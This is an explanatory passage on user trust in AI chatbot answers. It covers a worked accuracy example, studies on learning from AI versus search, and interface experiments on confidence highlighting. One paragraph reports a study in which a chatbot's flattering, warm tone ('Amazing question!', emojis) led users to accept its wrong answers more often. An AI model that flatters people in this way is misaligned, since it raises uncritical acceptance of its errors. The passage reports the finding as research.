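How much a user should trust a model depends on how often the model is right. In an invented example, a trusting user gets the correct answer 95 percent of the time when the model is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. A sceptical user gets it 80 percent of the time when the model is right and 50 percent of the time when it is wrong.

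| Model's accuracy | Trusting user correct | Sceptical user correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% |
| 67% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 77% |

The sceptic does better than the trusting user when the chatbot is wrong half the time, as in the experiment, but worse when it is right nine times in ten, because the sceptic rejects so many correct answers. Studies that use deliberately bad answers can therefore make distrust seem more useful than it is with current models. But a model may be 95 percent accurate on single facts and much less accurate on complete lists, so the right amount of trust depends on the request. A user who could tell which answers were doubtful, and checked only those, would do better than both the sceptic and the trusting user.

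People who don't use AI don't necessarily distrust its answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten adults who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited concerns about privacy or accuracy. Someone who has no questions that need a chatbot isn't relying on it too little.

### What people learn along the way

People who search for themselves often learn more than the answer they were looking for. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) tested whether AI answers reduce this extra learning. In seven experiments with about 10,000 participants in total, people learned about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from AI summaries or web links and then wrote advice about it.

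People who had used AI felt that they had learned less. They also put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and less original, and other people were less inclined to follow it. This was true even when both groups had the same core facts. AI users still felt their knowledge was shallower when the AI's answer included live web links. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the work of finding and combining sources, which people skip when they read a summary.

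One objection is that advice is an indirect measure of knowledge, since a person can know a lot about gardening and still write short, dull advice about it. When Luettgau and colleagues tested political knowledge directly, people who had used a chatbot gained as much as those who had used a search engine. The results may be compatible, because chatbot users could remember as many facts but have less to say about how they fit together. Another objection is that AI often saves time that a learner could spend on further reading, which a comparison of one task with each tool doesn't capture.

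For many questions with several constraints, people want a correct answer rather than to learn about the sources. A student looking for small countries to use in a case study, for example, needs a correct list and doesn't need to know his or her way around World Bank tables. But some of what people learn while searching, such as which years a table covers, helps them notice mistakes in the result.

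### Interface changes that affect reliance

Since people aren't good at choosing which answers to check, several teams have tried interfaces that mark the doubtful ones. Spatharioti and colleagues followed their SUV experiment with a second one, in which the AI tool coloured its text to mark information that might be wrong. People spotted the wrong measurements substantially more often and made better choices. Aral and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such highlighting reduces overreliance without slowing people down, and recommend that search companies adopt it.

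Li and Aral's results seem less encouraging, because highlighting lowered trust in their experiment even when some of it marked high-confidence text. They conclude that people trust AI less when it states its confidence, whether high or low. But the experiment doesn't show that high confidence lowers trust by itself, because participants saw either orange marks alone, which showed low confidence, or orange marks mixed with green ones, which showed high confidence. Trust also fell less with the mixture than with orange alone, as one would expect if people paid attention to the colours.

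The two studies also measured different things. Each choice in the study by Spatharioti and colleagues had a correct answer, so they could tell whether people lost trust in wrong figures, which is an improvement, or in correct ones, which is a loss. Li and Aral asked only for ratings, so they could not make this distinction. Highlighting also depends on the model's confidence, which is often too high after a long search. A figure for the wrong year, copied accurately from a real page, might well appear in green.

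A warm tone has the opposite effect from a warning and makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and these participants agreed with its wrong answers more often. Their estimate implies that someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a two in three chance with the warm one, though the uncertainty is wide, from 52 to 80 percent. Agreement with right answers rose by nearly as much, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people agree with the chatbot more often whether it is right or wrong. The warm tone had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right.

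Li and Aral showed some participants Google's own explanation of how its AI summaries work, and their trust did not change on average. People who had never used such tools did become more trusting, but that isn't clearly an improvement, since the explanation told them that high-quality web results reduce errors. People also trusted an answer less when they saw that a low percentage of other users had found it helpful, although Li and Aral had picked the percentages at random.

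Aral and colleagues also recommend linking each important claim to the exact passage that supports it. These links would make checking quicker and bad citations easier to expose, but Li and Aral's experiment suggests that they could also raise trust among people who never click them. Users can already ask the model for a neutral tone, a quotation for every constraint, and a mark beside any figure whose year or definition it couldn't confirm.
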